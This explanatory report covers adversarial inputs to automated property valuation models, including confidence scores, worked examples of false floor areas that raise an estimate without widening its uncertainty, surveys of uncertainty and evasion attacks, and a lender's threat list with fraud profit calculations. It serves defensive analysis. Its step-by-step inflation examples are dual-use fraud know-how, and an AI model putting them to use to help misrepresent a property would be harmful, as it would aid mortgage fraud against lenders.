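# Crafted inputs that mislead automated valuation models, and their detection by input checks, ensembles and out-of-distribution tests

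## What an automated valuation model does and how it reports confidence

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer model that estimates what an asset would sell for, without a human appraiser. The asset is usually a home, but *Automated valuation models (AVMs)* (2022), a review by RICS, the professional body for chartered surveyors, also covers offices, businesses and, in one case, about 180,000 motor vehicles. Along with the price, many AVMs report how accurate the estimate is likely to be, and lenders use that measure to decide which homes a person should review. Someone who wants a bigger loan or a better offer therefore has a reason to supply features that raise the estimate while keeping the stated confidence high.

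### What goes in, and who acts on the result

The input to an AVM is a row of recorded facts about one home. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) uses 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo. Its rows are fairly typical and cover living area, bedrooms, floor, age, coordinates, distance to the coast, balcony, lift, homes nearby and month of sale. A zero for balcony can mean either that the flat has none or that nobody recorded whether it has one. *Learning Real Estate Automated Valuation Models from Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Bergadano, Bertilone and colleagues, 2019) uses richer rows for Turin, where professional appraisers recorded the state of maintenance, the quality of the finish and the view. Most AVMs lack these details. Hjort and colleagues note that the floor plan and the standard of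 the interior are also usually missing from the data. Firms that test AVMs told RICS that at most four or five features dominate the estimate, whatever else a vendor adds.

Some of the facts that an automated valuation model (AVM) uses come from people with a stake in the valuation. The US property website Zillow lists its sources in *What is a Zestimate?* as public records, estate agents' listing databases and details submitted by users. ICE, a mortgage-technology vendor, describes a product in *Data & analytics* that combines an AVM with photographs supplied by the borrower. Image software can look for a swimming pool, check the size of a house or judge how dilapidated it is, which saves the cost of a visit.

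Lenders are the main users, and RICS notes that they use AVMs particularly for remortgages and low-risk loans. The UK lender Vida Homeloans accepts an AVM's figure up to £500,000 or 75% of the home's value, and uses a physical valuation where the model cannot produce one, according to MoneyAge's *Vida Homeloans integrates AVM into mortgage application process*. United Trust Bank reports that AVMs have made up 52% of its valuations for bridging loans (short-term loans secured on property) since the start of 2026, according to MoneyAge's *Half of UTB’s bridging loan valuations now automated*. These two lenders may be further along than most, since PwC's *AVM Benchmarking Survey* (2026) describes UK mortgage lenders as moving towards wider use "from a low and uneven starting point". Tax authorities also use AVMs to value whole districts, and companies that buy homes directly from their owners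 use them to set offers.

### The main designs

Whatever the model's design, its builder starts from past sales. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) writes these data as pairs (Xᵢ, yᵢ), where Xᵢ is the features of home i and yᵢ is its price. Training means finding a function whose predictions are as close as possible to the recorded prices, often measured by squared error.

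The oldest approach is hedonic regression, which prices each characteristic of a home separately. Bergadano and colleagues write it as V = η + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₙfₙ + ε, where the f's are features such as floor area, the β's are their fitted prices, η is a constant for the local area and ε is a correction for the particular home. If the fitted price of a square metre is 4,000, entering ten extra square metres on the form adds 40,000 to the estimate, whatever the size of the home.

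A comparables-based model works more like a human appraiser. For each home, it selects recent sales of similar homes nearby, adjusts their prices for the differences, and combines them. The European AVM Alliance's *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* treats this as the more specific method because each home gets its own list of comparables, chosen by full address and characteristics. The quality of the list depends on which prices are public. Italian sale deeds are not public, so the comparables in Turin included advertised prices, which are upper bounds because buyers can still negotiate.

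Boosted decision trees are common in modern AVMs. A single tree splits the homes by one feature after another (over or under 60 square metres, east or west of some longitude) until each home is in a final group, or leaf, where every home gets the same value. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. This method handles interactions between features well, such as a lift that adds a lot to the value of a flat on the sixth floor and nothing on the first. The estimate stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them. Beyond the last threshold it does not change, so a flat of 343 square metres (the largest in Oslo's data) and one of 3,000 would get the same value if their other features were the same.

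Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. They can process photographs and text as well as numbers. Zillow uses a neural network for its published estimates. Other vendors combine different types of model; ATTOM, a US data company, blends them according to the data it holds on each home.

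### From errors to a confidence score

The measure with the clearest meaning is the forecast standard deviation (FSD), the expected spread of the percentage error of one estimate. Gordon, in *Metrics Matter*, explained it to lenders in 2005 as director of collateral modelling at Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages. Take an estimate of 400,000 with an FSD of 8%. Eight per cent of 400,000 is 32,000, so if errors are roughly normal, about two such homes in three will sell for between 368,000 and 432,000. Doubling the width to 336,000–464,000 should cover about 95%. (Strictly, the European AVM Alliance measures error as a percentage of the true value and not of the estimate, which moves the first range to about 370,000–435,000. Practitioners ignore this.)

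A vendor can calculate the FSD from past errors. In the simplest version, claimed in the patent *Method and apparatus for constructing a forecast standard deviation*, the vendor sorts an area's properties into groups and calculates a standard deviation for each group. A new home is assigned its group's standard deviation. ATTOM instead trains a second model to predict the likely error from the home's location, characteristics and track record. In both versions, the confidence and the price depend on the same kind of recorded facts, so a false fact can change which group a home falls into.

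The alternative is to take the spread from the valuation model's own predictive distribution, where a wide distribution means low confidence. Plain boosted trees return only a single number, so they don't provide a distribution. A builder can train them to predict, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the price as well as the median, or to assign a probability to each of a set of price bins.

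Hjort and colleagues study conformal prediction, which puts a range around the output of any model. In the version that needs less computation, the builder sets aside some sales from training, values those homes, and records the absolute error of each. If 90% of these errors are below some amount q, then the estimate plus or minus q is a 90% range for the next home. The errors need not follow a normal curve, but the guarantee holds only if the next home comes from the same pool as the homes set aside. It therefore does not apply to a home whose features someone has chosen to mislead the model. Even without such manipulation, the guarantee holds only on average over the city. In Oslo, the plain method gave ranges that were too wide in some districts and too narrow in others, and giving nearby sales more weight made the coverage more even.

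Lenders often receive a confidence score with no obvious unit. One home could get "92", "B" and "High" from three vendors, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (2025) illustrates. HouseCanary's *When generating an automated valuation for a property, how are Confidence Scores* explains that its score is 1 minus the forecast standard deviation (FSD), so an FSD of 0.12 becomes 88%. That 88% is not the probability that the valuation is right. MISMO, the US mortgage industry's standards body, has proposed a common score from 0 to 100% tied to a margin of 10% either side of market value. The proposal came ahead of a federal quality-control rule for AVMs that took effect in October 2025. MISMO's *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance* (2025) lists the standard as a Candidate Recommendation. The table compares the scales;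 its last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| FSD | HouseCanary score and band | Freddie Mac band in 2005, from Gordon | Chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92%, high | high | 79% |
| 14% | 86%, high | medium | 52% |
| 25% | 75%, medium | low | 31% |

A lender can check an FSD without knowing how the vendor calculated it. Gordon recommends taking sales too recent to be in the public records, drawing a range of one FSD on either side of each estimate, and counting how many sale prices fall inside. At least 68% of them should. Ranges of 1.28 and 1.65 FSDs on either side should contain about 80% and 90% of the prices.

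### How accurate vendors say they are

Nearly all current accuracy figures come from the companies that sell or publish the estimates. In *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, Firks, an Illinois estate agent, quotes Zillow's figures as of August 8, 2026. The median error, which half the estimates fall below, is 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes that are not. Redfin, a competing website, gives 1.96% for homes on the market. ATTOM (2026) claims 2.9%, with more than 80% of valuations within 10% of the sale price.

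The figures for homes on the market are small partly because of the asking price, which Zillow says its model uses once a home is listed. The European AVM Alliance recommends that lenders comparing several AVMs exclude any case where a model may already have had the asking price. A home being remortgaged usually has no listing, so the 7.20% figure is more relevant to remortgages.

ATTOM's two figures also suggest that large errors are a good deal more common than a lender would expect from the median error. If errors followed a normal curve with the same spread for all homes, a median error of 2.9% would put about 98% of valuations within 10%. ATTOM reports only "more than 80%", which could include 98%, but a vendor that had reached 98% would presumably report that figure. Pooling easy-to-value homes with hard ones could account for much of the gap, so the figures do not show that any single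 home's FSD is wrong.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and unfamiliar homes

Part of any error would remain however much data the builder collected, because the same flat on the same day could fetch different prices from different buyers. The European AVM Alliance lists this as "random error". Statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty, and this report calls it noise uncertainty. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty in the literature) comes from training on too few similar homes, and more sales data would reduce it. Valuing a two-room flat in a large block involves mostly noise uncertainty, while valuing a converted lighthouse involves a great deal of model uncertainty.

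A forecast standard deviation (FSD) built from past errors mixes uncertainty in the model with variation in sale prices. HouseCanary describes its FSD as an estimate of "model uncertainty", but a range calibrated to contain sale prices must also allow for haggling. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), a paper on property valuation, questions whether the two can be separated reliably and recommends that the system instead report what would narrow the range, such as a wider search for comparables. That may be right for ordinary lending, but the distinction matters more for crafted inputs. A false row can describe a kind of home that was rare in the model's training data, and a spread learned from ordinary sales may not reflect the added uncertainty.

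An input is in-distribution when it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. The Turin team dropped homes above 250 square metres, homes worth more than €700,000 and houses with a garage, so all of these are OOD for their model. Oslo's data contain no sales from the central district, Sentrum. A model will normally still return a price for an OOD home unless someone has built in a refusal. The combination of values matters as much as each value alone. For example, 30 square metres and five bedrooms are each within Oslo's range, but would hardly occur together. Training data also contain errors, such as a 99th floor recorded in Oslo, where no building is anywhere near that tall.

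### Errors that happen, errors that people pick, errors that people cause

Nobody causes ordinary valuation errors on purpose. An estimate might be off by 6% because the last three sales in the street were unusual, and over many homes the overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel.

Valuation errors stop cancelling out once somebody can choose which estimates to act on. Suppose a company offers its AVM's estimate to every owner in a town, the errors are normal with an FSD of 8% and no bias, and owners know what their homes are worth. Only owners whose offers are too high accept. The average error over all offers is zero, but over the homes the company buys it is about 6.4%, or some 25,500 on a home worth 400,000. This can happen without anyone falsifying data, because a seller may know about a problem, such as a damp cellar, that the model's input data doesn't record. Gordon's 68% check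 would still pass on the purchased homes, since it ignores whether errors are too high or too low. Zillow gave up buying homes in November 2021, but RICS reports market volatility as the reason, so the episode is weak evidence of selection.

When an owner records a loft as a fourth bedroom, the row is a crafted input, or adversarial input, because someone acted to produce the error. A crafted input need not contain a lie. A borrower who photographs only the renovated kitchen has also caused an error. Checking the row against a building permit may expose the loft, but it will not reveal the damp cellar, because every recorded fact in that case is true.

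Changing the input to a finished model in this way is an evasion attack. A poisoning attack corrupts the data used to train or update the model. For example, two relatives might register a sale between themselves at an inflated price, which then enters the next training set alongside the house's features. ATTOM says it removes sales between connected parties to keep its data clean. The distinction between the two attacks is less clear in a comparables-based model, because the relatives' sale can serve as a comparable for the house next door as soon as it enters the database, without any retraining.

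## How a crafted input changes the value but not the confidence

A confidence score measures how closely a home's recorded features resemble those of past sales and how much the prices of similar homes varied, but not whether the features are true. If someone enters false features that describe an ordinary home, even a model that is working correctly will return the same price and confidence as it would for a real home with those features.

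### A worked example with two features

Take an invented town, with all prices in thousands of pounds. A builder fits a hedonic regression to 1,000 sales and gets:

value = 400 + 60a − 45d

Here a = (area − 90)/20, with area in square metres, and d = (distance − 2.5)/1.5, with distance to the nearest station in kilometres. The average home in the data has an area of 90 square metres and is 2.5 km from the nearest station. The standard deviations are 20 square metres and 1.5 km, so a and d are the numbers of standard deviations by which a home's area and distance differ from the average. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated and sale prices scatter around the formula with a standard deviation of 30.

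The home has 80 square metres and is 4 km from the station, so a = −0.5, d = 1 and the value is 400 − 30 − 45 = 325. The owner falsely reports 100 square metres and 1 km. Now a = 0.5 and d = −1, so the value is 400 + 30 + 45 = 475, which is 46% higher.

The predictive spread is the expected standard deviation of the sale price around the estimate. For this model it is:

spread = 30 × √(1 + (1 + a² + d²)/1,000)

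The leading 1 under the root represents noise uncertainty, and the other terms represent model uncertainty. These include a² and d² because the fitted prices of 60 and 45 are slightly uncertain, and an error in them changes the valuation more for a home far from average. Both rows have a² + d² = 1.25, so the spread is 30.03 for both the true row and the false one.

The estimated value depends on which side of the average a home is on, while the spread depends only on the home's distance from the average. Neither formula depends on whether the row is true. The 95% range for the false row is about 416 to 534, but the correct value is 325, five spreads below the estimate.

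Stated as a percentage, the confidence even improves. The FSD is 30.03/325 = 9.2% for the true row and 30.03/475 = 6.3% for the false one. A vendor that reports 1 minus the FSD would raise its score from 91% to 94%. (If the builder had modelled the logarithm of the price, the percentage spread would be the same for both rows and the score would not change.)

### Moving within well-covered data

The owner can get the same 475 by misreporting the home's details by less. Raising a by 0.8 and lowering d by 0.6 is a step of length 1, and it adds 48 + 27 = 75 to the value, the most that any step of that length can add. After two such steps, the home is reported as 112 square metres and 2.2 km from the station. Then a = 1.1 and d = −0.2, and a² + d² is again 1.25.

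In this model, every home worth less than the average has a mirror image that is worth more than the average by the same amount and has exactly the same spread. The spread doesn't rise between the two rows. It is 30.02 at the halfway point, which is closer to the average.

Even an absurd claim barely widens the total spread. If the owner reported 379 square metres at the average distance, the value would be 1,267 and the spread would be 33, only 10% wider than before, because with 1,000 sales model uncertainty is much smaller than noise. Model uncertainty alone rises from 1.4 for the true row to 13.7 for the home of 379 square metres, so a lender who could see it separately could detect the absurd claim. It stays at 1.4 for the home of 112 square metres, so the lender would still miss that more moderate claim.

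Correlated features help the lender a little. Suppose the two features were floor area and number of bedrooms, which usually rise together, and the owner claimed a floor area two standard deviations above average and a number of bedrooms two below. The spread would be 30.1 with no correlation, 30.4 at a realistic correlation of 0.7, and 35.5 at 0.98. An owner who inflates both features together avoids even this small increase in the spread.

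### Moving towards denser data

A false input can also raise the confidence by replacing an unusual home with a common one. Suppose the builder has only ten sales, with the same formula, averages and scatter. A home of 50 square metres, 7 km from the station, has a = −2 and d = 3. Its value is 145 and its spread is 46, or 32% of the value. If the owner instead reports the average home, with 90 square metres and 2.5 km, the value rises to 400 and the spread falls to 31, or 8%. A lender who refers homes with wide spreads to a valuer would refer this home if the owner reported it truthfully, but would accept the false report.

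The same thing can happen without a regression formula. If a vendor bases the FSD on past errors for a group of similar properties, an owner can move a converted chapel into a group with smaller errors by describing it as a terraced house. In a comparables-based model, the false description brings in more comparables, and their prices probably agree more closely.

### Leaving the data where the model stays confident

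Some models also stay confident about homes that resemble nothing in their data. A linear model extends a straight line beyond its data, where the true relationship may not follow that line. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) compares straight-line fits to two datasets, one with a linear relationship and one with a curved one. The typical errors inside the data were almost identical, at 0.31 and 0.30. Outside the data, the line was accurate for the linear relationship but misleading for the curved one. A lender therefore can't tell from a good fit to past sales whether the line will be accurate for a home unlike those sold before.

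Decision trees give flat estimates beyond the last threshold. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) examines how this affects confidence in the predictions of BART, a model that adds up many small trees. BART draws many versions of the whole sum, and the differences between versions give a range for each prediction. Standard software never places a threshold beyond the training data, so every version is flat there. The differences between versions therefore stop growing, and the ranges are much too narrow.

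This can happen even when no single input is extreme. Wang and colleagues count a point as outside the data if it falls outside the range of the training examples in its own leaf. A home of 30 square metres with five bedrooms could be such a point. To address this, they attach to each leaf a second model whose uncertainty grows with distance from those examples, and *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes a similar design. The flat shape does at least limit what an attacker can gain by exaggerating an input.

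Predicting percentiles of the price directly doesn't solve the problem. *Engression* (2023) tests several standard ways of calculating a 95% range, including one built on decision trees. With most of them, about 95% of the training points fell inside the range. Beyond the training data, the ranges missed many of the test points.

Neural networks can become more certain with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for classifiers built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The argument goes as follows:

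1. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, the score of every class is a straight-line function of the features.
2. Take almost any input and multiply all its features by a larger and larger number. At some point the input enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From there on, the scores change in straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit.
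4. The network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class 88% and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. Hein and colleagues also show that networks which score an input by its distance from stored points avoid the problem, because their outputs drift towards equal probabilities for all classes.

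The theorem covers an AVM that assigns probabilities to price bins, provided that it accepts numeric inputs of any size. It doesn't directly cover photographs, because pixel values have fixed limits, and it doesn't cover regression. But a ReLU network that outputs a price and the logarithm of its spread is also piecewise linear. Far from the data, its stated spread could grow or shrink towards zero, depending on a slope that hasn't been tested against any sale.

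### Searching for a high value and a low uncertainty together

A lender might have a person review every valuation with unusual uncertainty. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tried a similar rule on Gaussian process classifiers, which compare a new input with the training examples and report more uncertainty when few of them are close. They found the ranges that held 95% of the uncertainty values and 95% of the average outputs for unmodified inputs, and rejected any input whose values fell outside these ranges.

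One test involved separating spam from ordinary mail in a set of 4,601 emails. Some attacks changed a few features by a large amount, and the rule rejected 97–100% of those emails, compared with 8% of unmodified ones. Another attack, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the total change, measured as straight-line distance. The rule rejected at most 0.2% of these emails, so they passed more easily than unmodified ones, much like the false average home in the town with ten sales. However, the researchers had crafted them against other networks, and many failed as attacks because the Gaussian process classifier still labelled 62–95% of them correctly. On a malware dataset, the rule rejected crafted files no more often than unmodified ones.

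None of those attackers was trying to lower the uncertainty. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made it part of the attacker's goal. For an input x, their attack looks for the smallest change δ that meets two conditions:

- confidence(x + δ) > 0.95, where the confidence is in the wrong answer
- uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

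The attack succeeded every time against a Gaussian process classifier, on spam and on four image tasks, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty low required only slightly larger changes to the inputs. The average change per feature rose from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam and from 0.029 to 0.030 on images of handwritten 3s and 8s. The same inputs also misled Bayesian neural networks, which the attack had not used. These networks often gave their wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty.

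Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures cannot serve as a defence. This seems right for attackers who optimise for the uncertainty score, but it is too strong for careless ones, since the 2017 rule caught nearly all the crude changes to emails.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, report a similar sequence for photographs. An uncertainty check caught 96% of crafted images and wrongly rejected 1% of normal ones. A later attack that also lowered the uncertainty got past this check 98% of the time, but it needed very large changes. Uncertainty rises near the border between classes, so the attacker has to push the image well past it. A price has no such border, and in the two-feature example the spread dips slightly on the way from 325 to 475. Valuation models may therefore be easier to attack in this respect than image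 classifiers, although none of these experiments included a valuation model.

An owner may only need to raise the confidence. Suppose an AVM already overvalues a house because its data don't record subsidence, but the confidence is too low for automatic acceptance. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack for this kind of situation, tested on image classifiers. It changes the input by a small step that raises the confidence of wrong answers and lowers the confidence of right ones. If the step changes the answer, the attack uses a smaller one. In the strongest test on one network, about 20% of the most confident answers were wrong, while overall accuracy was unchanged.

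Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants with the highest confidence. Monitoring the model's accuracy would not alert this lender, because the attack leaves accuracy unchanged. They suggest, without testing it, that the attack could work on regression if the attacker made several models agree more closely wherever the error was large. The attacker would have to know which predictions are wrong. This is difficult for an outsider attacking thousands of images, but a homeowner usually knows about a defect, such as subsidence, that makes the valuation wrong.

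Ledda and colleagues call this an overconfidence attack. The opposite, an underconfidence attack, makes sound predictions look unreliable, and someone could use it to overload a lender's reviewers. An overconfidence attack can also start from an input unlike anything in the training data. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives examples in which small changes to images of this kind pushed the confidence above 90%, even for an ensemble trained to resist attack. Training on crafted inputs may still help. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues found in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) that it narrows the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach.

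### Attacks on models that predict numbers

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) comes closest to the valuation problem. It studies attacks on Bayesian models, which keep many plausible sets of coefficients instead of a single best one and so produce a distribution of outcomes for each input.

The attacker starts from a true row x and may submit any row x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε limits the total change. In a point attack, the attacker looks for the x′ that brings an expected value, such as the predicted price, as close as possible to a target G*. In a distribution attack, the attacker specifies a complete target distribution, including its average and variance, and looks for the x′ whose predictions come closest to it in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

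For a linear model, the best point attack can be calculated exactly by changing the features in proportion to their coefficients. This rule produced the home of 112 square metres at 2.2 km. For other models, Arce and colleagues search step by step. At each step, they draw sets of coefficients from the model, estimate how the expected price responds to each feature, and change the features slightly to move the price towards the target. If a step takes the row over budget, they bring it back to the limit and continue.

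#### California house prices

One of their tests uses the California Housing data, which has 20,640 records, each with eight features and a district's median house value as the outcome. The model is a linear regression, and the attacker wants it to predict twice the average value. Without an attack, the typical distance between the prediction and this target is 2.27. It falls to 0.36 with a budget of 0.2, and to 0.025 with 0.5. The usual version of this dataset gives values in units of $100,000, so the first two figures would be about $227,000 and $36,000. The attack was less effective on a model of buildings' heating needs, where the distance fell only from 5.96 to 4.94 and then to 3.52.

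Arce and colleagues describe a budget of 0.2 as a small manipulation, but it may not be small. The features in their published wine example all lie between 0 and 0.5, which suggests that they rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 across the data. On that scale, a change of 0.2 can be a fifth of a feature's range. For floor area in the Oslo sales, that would be more than 60 square metres. The result shows how far an attacker can move a linear price model, but it is weak evidence that the manipulation would go unnoticed.

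#### A winery that misreports its wine

In the wine example, a winery measures eleven chemical indicators and reports slightly altered figures to a rating agency. The agency predicts the quality y with a small Bayesian neural network, and the value of a bottle is exp(y²/100) minus the cost of production. With the true indicators, the expected value is about 1.4. The winery wants to raise this to 3, and a perturbation budget of 0.5 is enough to do so.

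Arce and colleagues also publish the individual changes for a budget of 0.3. If the budget limits the sum of the changes, the attack alters six of the eleven indicators and uses more than half of the budget on one of them. They suggest that the agency give such influential features extra protection. If the budget limits the straight-line distance, all eleven indicators change. One drops by 0.133 from 0.006, so its declared value is negative. If zero is the lowest value in the data, a simple range check would catch this wine. The budget is the attack's only constraint, so the false row doesn't have to describe a possible wine.

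#### What happened to the uncertainty

In all of Arce and colleagues' regression experiments on the whole distribution, the attacker tried to raise the variance. In the wine experiment, the attacker aimed for twice the average quality and four times the variance. With a budget of 0.7, the variance rose, and the predicted probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 went from almost zero to over 0.9. A borrower usually wants the variance to fall or stay the same, but Arce and colleagues showed lowered uncertainty only on images. They trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it pictures of letters, for which its uncertainty is normally high. A budget of 0.5 almost erased the difference in uncertainty between letters and digits, although lowering the uncertainty was harder than raising it.

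Their simplest regression test agrees with the two-feature example. With 1,000 observations and uncorrelated features, the attack couldn't change the variance, because nearly all of it was noise. It could raise the variance when the features had a correlation of about 0.98. When the variance hardly moves, a borrower can raise the price without setting off a check on the spread.

#### Attackers who know only part of the model

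Most owners will not have a copy of the lender's model. Arce and colleagues repeated the wine attack with several gaps in the attacker's knowledge. The table shows the remaining distance from the target of 3 at a budget of 0.5, and its last column compares this with the starting distance of about 1.6.

| What the attacker does not know | Remaining distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
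| Nothing is missing | close to 0 | nearly all |
| The network's architecture | close to 0 | nearly all |
| The 4 least predictive of the 11 features | 0.43 | 73% |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 | 54% |
| The 4 most predictive of the 11 features | 1.36 | 15% |

Hiding the most predictive features blocked most of the attack, but hiding the architecture made almost no difference. In a separate linear test, the attacker had different data from the same source and different starting assumptions, and no attempt to raise the variance succeeded at any budget. Arce and colleagues take this as a sign that secrecy can help but is only a partial solution.

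The features used in property valuation are hard to keep secret, because any owner could guess that floor area is among the four or five that affect the estimate most.

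## Listing who can change which inputs, and what they gain

Owners can guess which features drive an estimate, so a lender should assume that they know, and ask which of those features owners could falsify and whether the gain would justify the effort. The answers form a list with one row for each input. The list helps the lender decide where to spend money on checks and helps a tester decide which attacks are realistic.

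### Filling in the list

For each input, the lender records who supplies it, who gains if it is wrong, the cheapest way to falsify it, and what evidence could expose the falsehood. The lender also records how many times an outsider can change the input and see the new estimate without paying.

Motives depend on what the estimate is for. Someone selling to a home-buying company wants a high estimate, as does a borrower who needs a larger loan. A broker who earns commission when the loan completes shares the borrower's interest, and one who can order several AVMs may submit the highest result. Taxpayers want a low estimate, and so do buyers while they are negotiating. The same owner can therefore gain by reporting a floor area of 92 square metres on a loan application and 80 on a tax return.

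The table gives this list for a lender that values ordinary homes. The entries are judgements about a typical market, and a lender would replace them with its own. "Up" means a seller, borrower or broker gains from a false input that raises the estimate, and "down" means a taxpayer or buyer gains from one that lowers it.

| Input | Who supplies it | Who gains | Cheapest falsehood | What could expose it | Free queries |
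|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Public records, owner, agent | Up and down | Typing a number, or altering a floor plan | A survey or building records | Several, on sites that let owners edit |
| Bedrooms | Public records, owner, agent | Up and down | Calling a loft a bedroom | A floor plan or permit | Several, as for floor area |
| Year of last remodel | Owner, permits | Mostly up | Typing a year | A permit, if the work needed one | Several, as for floor area |
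| Condition | Owner, agent, sometimes an appraiser | Up and down | Leaving out the damp | A visit | Few |
| Photographs | Owner, agent, borrower | Mostly up | A few minutes of editing | The original file or a new photograph | Depends on the product |
| Location | Address and map | Up and down | Giving another home's address | A map and the title deed | Many, by looking up other homes |
| Asking price | Seller, agent | Mostly up | Asking for more | Nothing, since any asking price is genuine | One for each price change |
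| Comparable sales | Sale records | Up and down | Selling to a relative at a false price | A link between the two parties | Very few |

Condition and photographs look like the most vulnerable inputs, because an owner can easily misrepresent them and a lender may have to visit the property to find out. A false floor area is just as easy to submit and probably changes the estimate more, but a lender can check it against records. Location also has a large effect on value, but an owner can hardly falsify it because the loan is tied to a specific house.

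Anyone can query valuation models for free on public websites. Zillow, for example, publishes estimates for more than 110 million US homes, which anyone can compare with the homes' listed features. Owners can also change the inputs. According to a guide that Zillow wrote for estate agents, an owner who proves ownership can enter a new floor area, lot size or number of bedrooms and see the new estimate at once. Zillow tells agents to make such changes before the home goes on sale. When the feature was new, RISMedia (2015) reported that an edit had previously taken up to several weeks to affect the estimate. According to Zillow's current help page, most estimates update several times a week, so an owner may now have to wait a few days between trials.

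That is still enough to learn roughly how much the model adds for an extra bedroom or ten square metres. A borrower can query a lender's private AVM far less often, perhaps once per application. A broker who submits hundreds of applications a year sees hundreds of results, so the lender should count the broker's queries separately.

### Comparing the gain with the cost

Most research on crafted inputs, including that of Arce and colleagues, limits how far an attacker can move an input from its original values. This works for photographs, where a small change is hard to see, but makes less sense for a table of facts. Nobody can say how far a terraced house is from a detached one, and an owner who wants a bigger loan has no reason to prefer a small lie if a big one is no more likely to be caught.

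Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, limit the attacker by money instead. Changing the true row x into a false row x* has a cost c(x, x*), and a successful attack brings a gain g(x*). The attacker's utility is the difference:

utility = g(x*) − c(x, x*)

The attacker goes ahead if the utility is at least τ, the smallest profit worth the effort. If the gain g is fixed, the attacker will spend at most g − τ. This limit varies by applicant, so someone who stands to gain £50,000 will be willing to spend more on false documents than someone who stands to gain £500.

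Kireev and colleagues tested the idea on models that detect Twitter bots, fraudulent card payments and home-loan applicants likely to default, and gave each change a price. On a loan application, a different email address cost $0.10, a new phone number $10, and a temporary transfer of a car's ownership $100. Raising the stated income by a dollar cost a dollar. Their attack changes one feature at a time, choosing whichever change moves the model's score most per dollar. It requires only the model's scores, but thousands of them, far more than an owner who edits facts by hand could collect.

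Kireev and colleagues report that nearly every attack on a neural network that screens card payments succeeded, with an average profit of about $125. For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. This overstates the gain from a mortgage because it counts the whole loan as profit, although the borrower has to repay it or can lose the home.

The lender rarely knows exactly what it costs to falsify an input, but a lower bound is enough. A model that is secure against someone who pays £50 for a false floor plan is also secure against someone who pays £200 for the same plan. The cost column should therefore give the price of the cheapest method anyone is likely to find.

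A lender could also remove every input that an applicant can falsify. Kireev and colleagues tried this, and the loss of accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.3% for bot detection and from 75.5% to 68.5% for card payments. In the home-loan data, where an applicant could alter 28 of the 33 features, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% of random guessing. An AVM without floor area or condition would probably lose a good deal of accuracy too, but a vendor can measure the loss on its own sales before deciding.

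### One false floor area and three motives

Take again the invented town, where a home of 80 square metres, 4 km from the station, is worth £325,000. Each square metre adds £3,000. Someone misreports the floor area by 12 square metres, which moves the estimate by £36,000. Suppose that altering the floor plan costs £200 and that being caught costs £5,000 in fees and lost time. The value of the lie depends on who tells it:

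- A seller adds the 12 square metres and sells to a company that pays whatever the AVM estimates. The gain is the full £36,000.
- A borrower adds them to get a larger loan from a lender that advances 75% of the value. The loan grows by £27,000. If the alternative was an unsecured loan at an interest rate five percentage points higher, the borrower saves £1,350 a year, or £6,750 over five years.
- A taxpayer leaves them out. With a property tax of 1% of the value, this saves £360 a year, or £1,800 over five years.

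If the chance of being caught is p, the expected profit is (1 − p) × gain − 200 − 5,000p.

| Who lies | Gain if nobody notices | Expected profit if p = 10% | Lying stops paying when p reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | £36,000 | £31,700 | 87% |
| Borrower | £6,750 | £5,375 | 56% |
| Taxpayer | £1,800 | £920 | 24% |

A distance budget would treat all three alike, since each changed the floor area by 0.6 standard deviations. It would also treat reporting the home as 1.2 km closer to the station as a similar change, since that is 0.8 standard deviations. This would add the same £36,000, but the lender calculates the distance to the station from the address, so the owner has no practical way to change it.

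The borrower in this example intends to repay. One who plans to default must inflate the estimate much more, because a lender that advances 75% of the estimated value lends more than the home is worth only when the estimate exceeds the true value by more than a third, which here means an estimate above £433,000. At the £475,000 estimate from the false row in the earlier example, the loan would be £356,250, which is £31,250 more than the home is worth.

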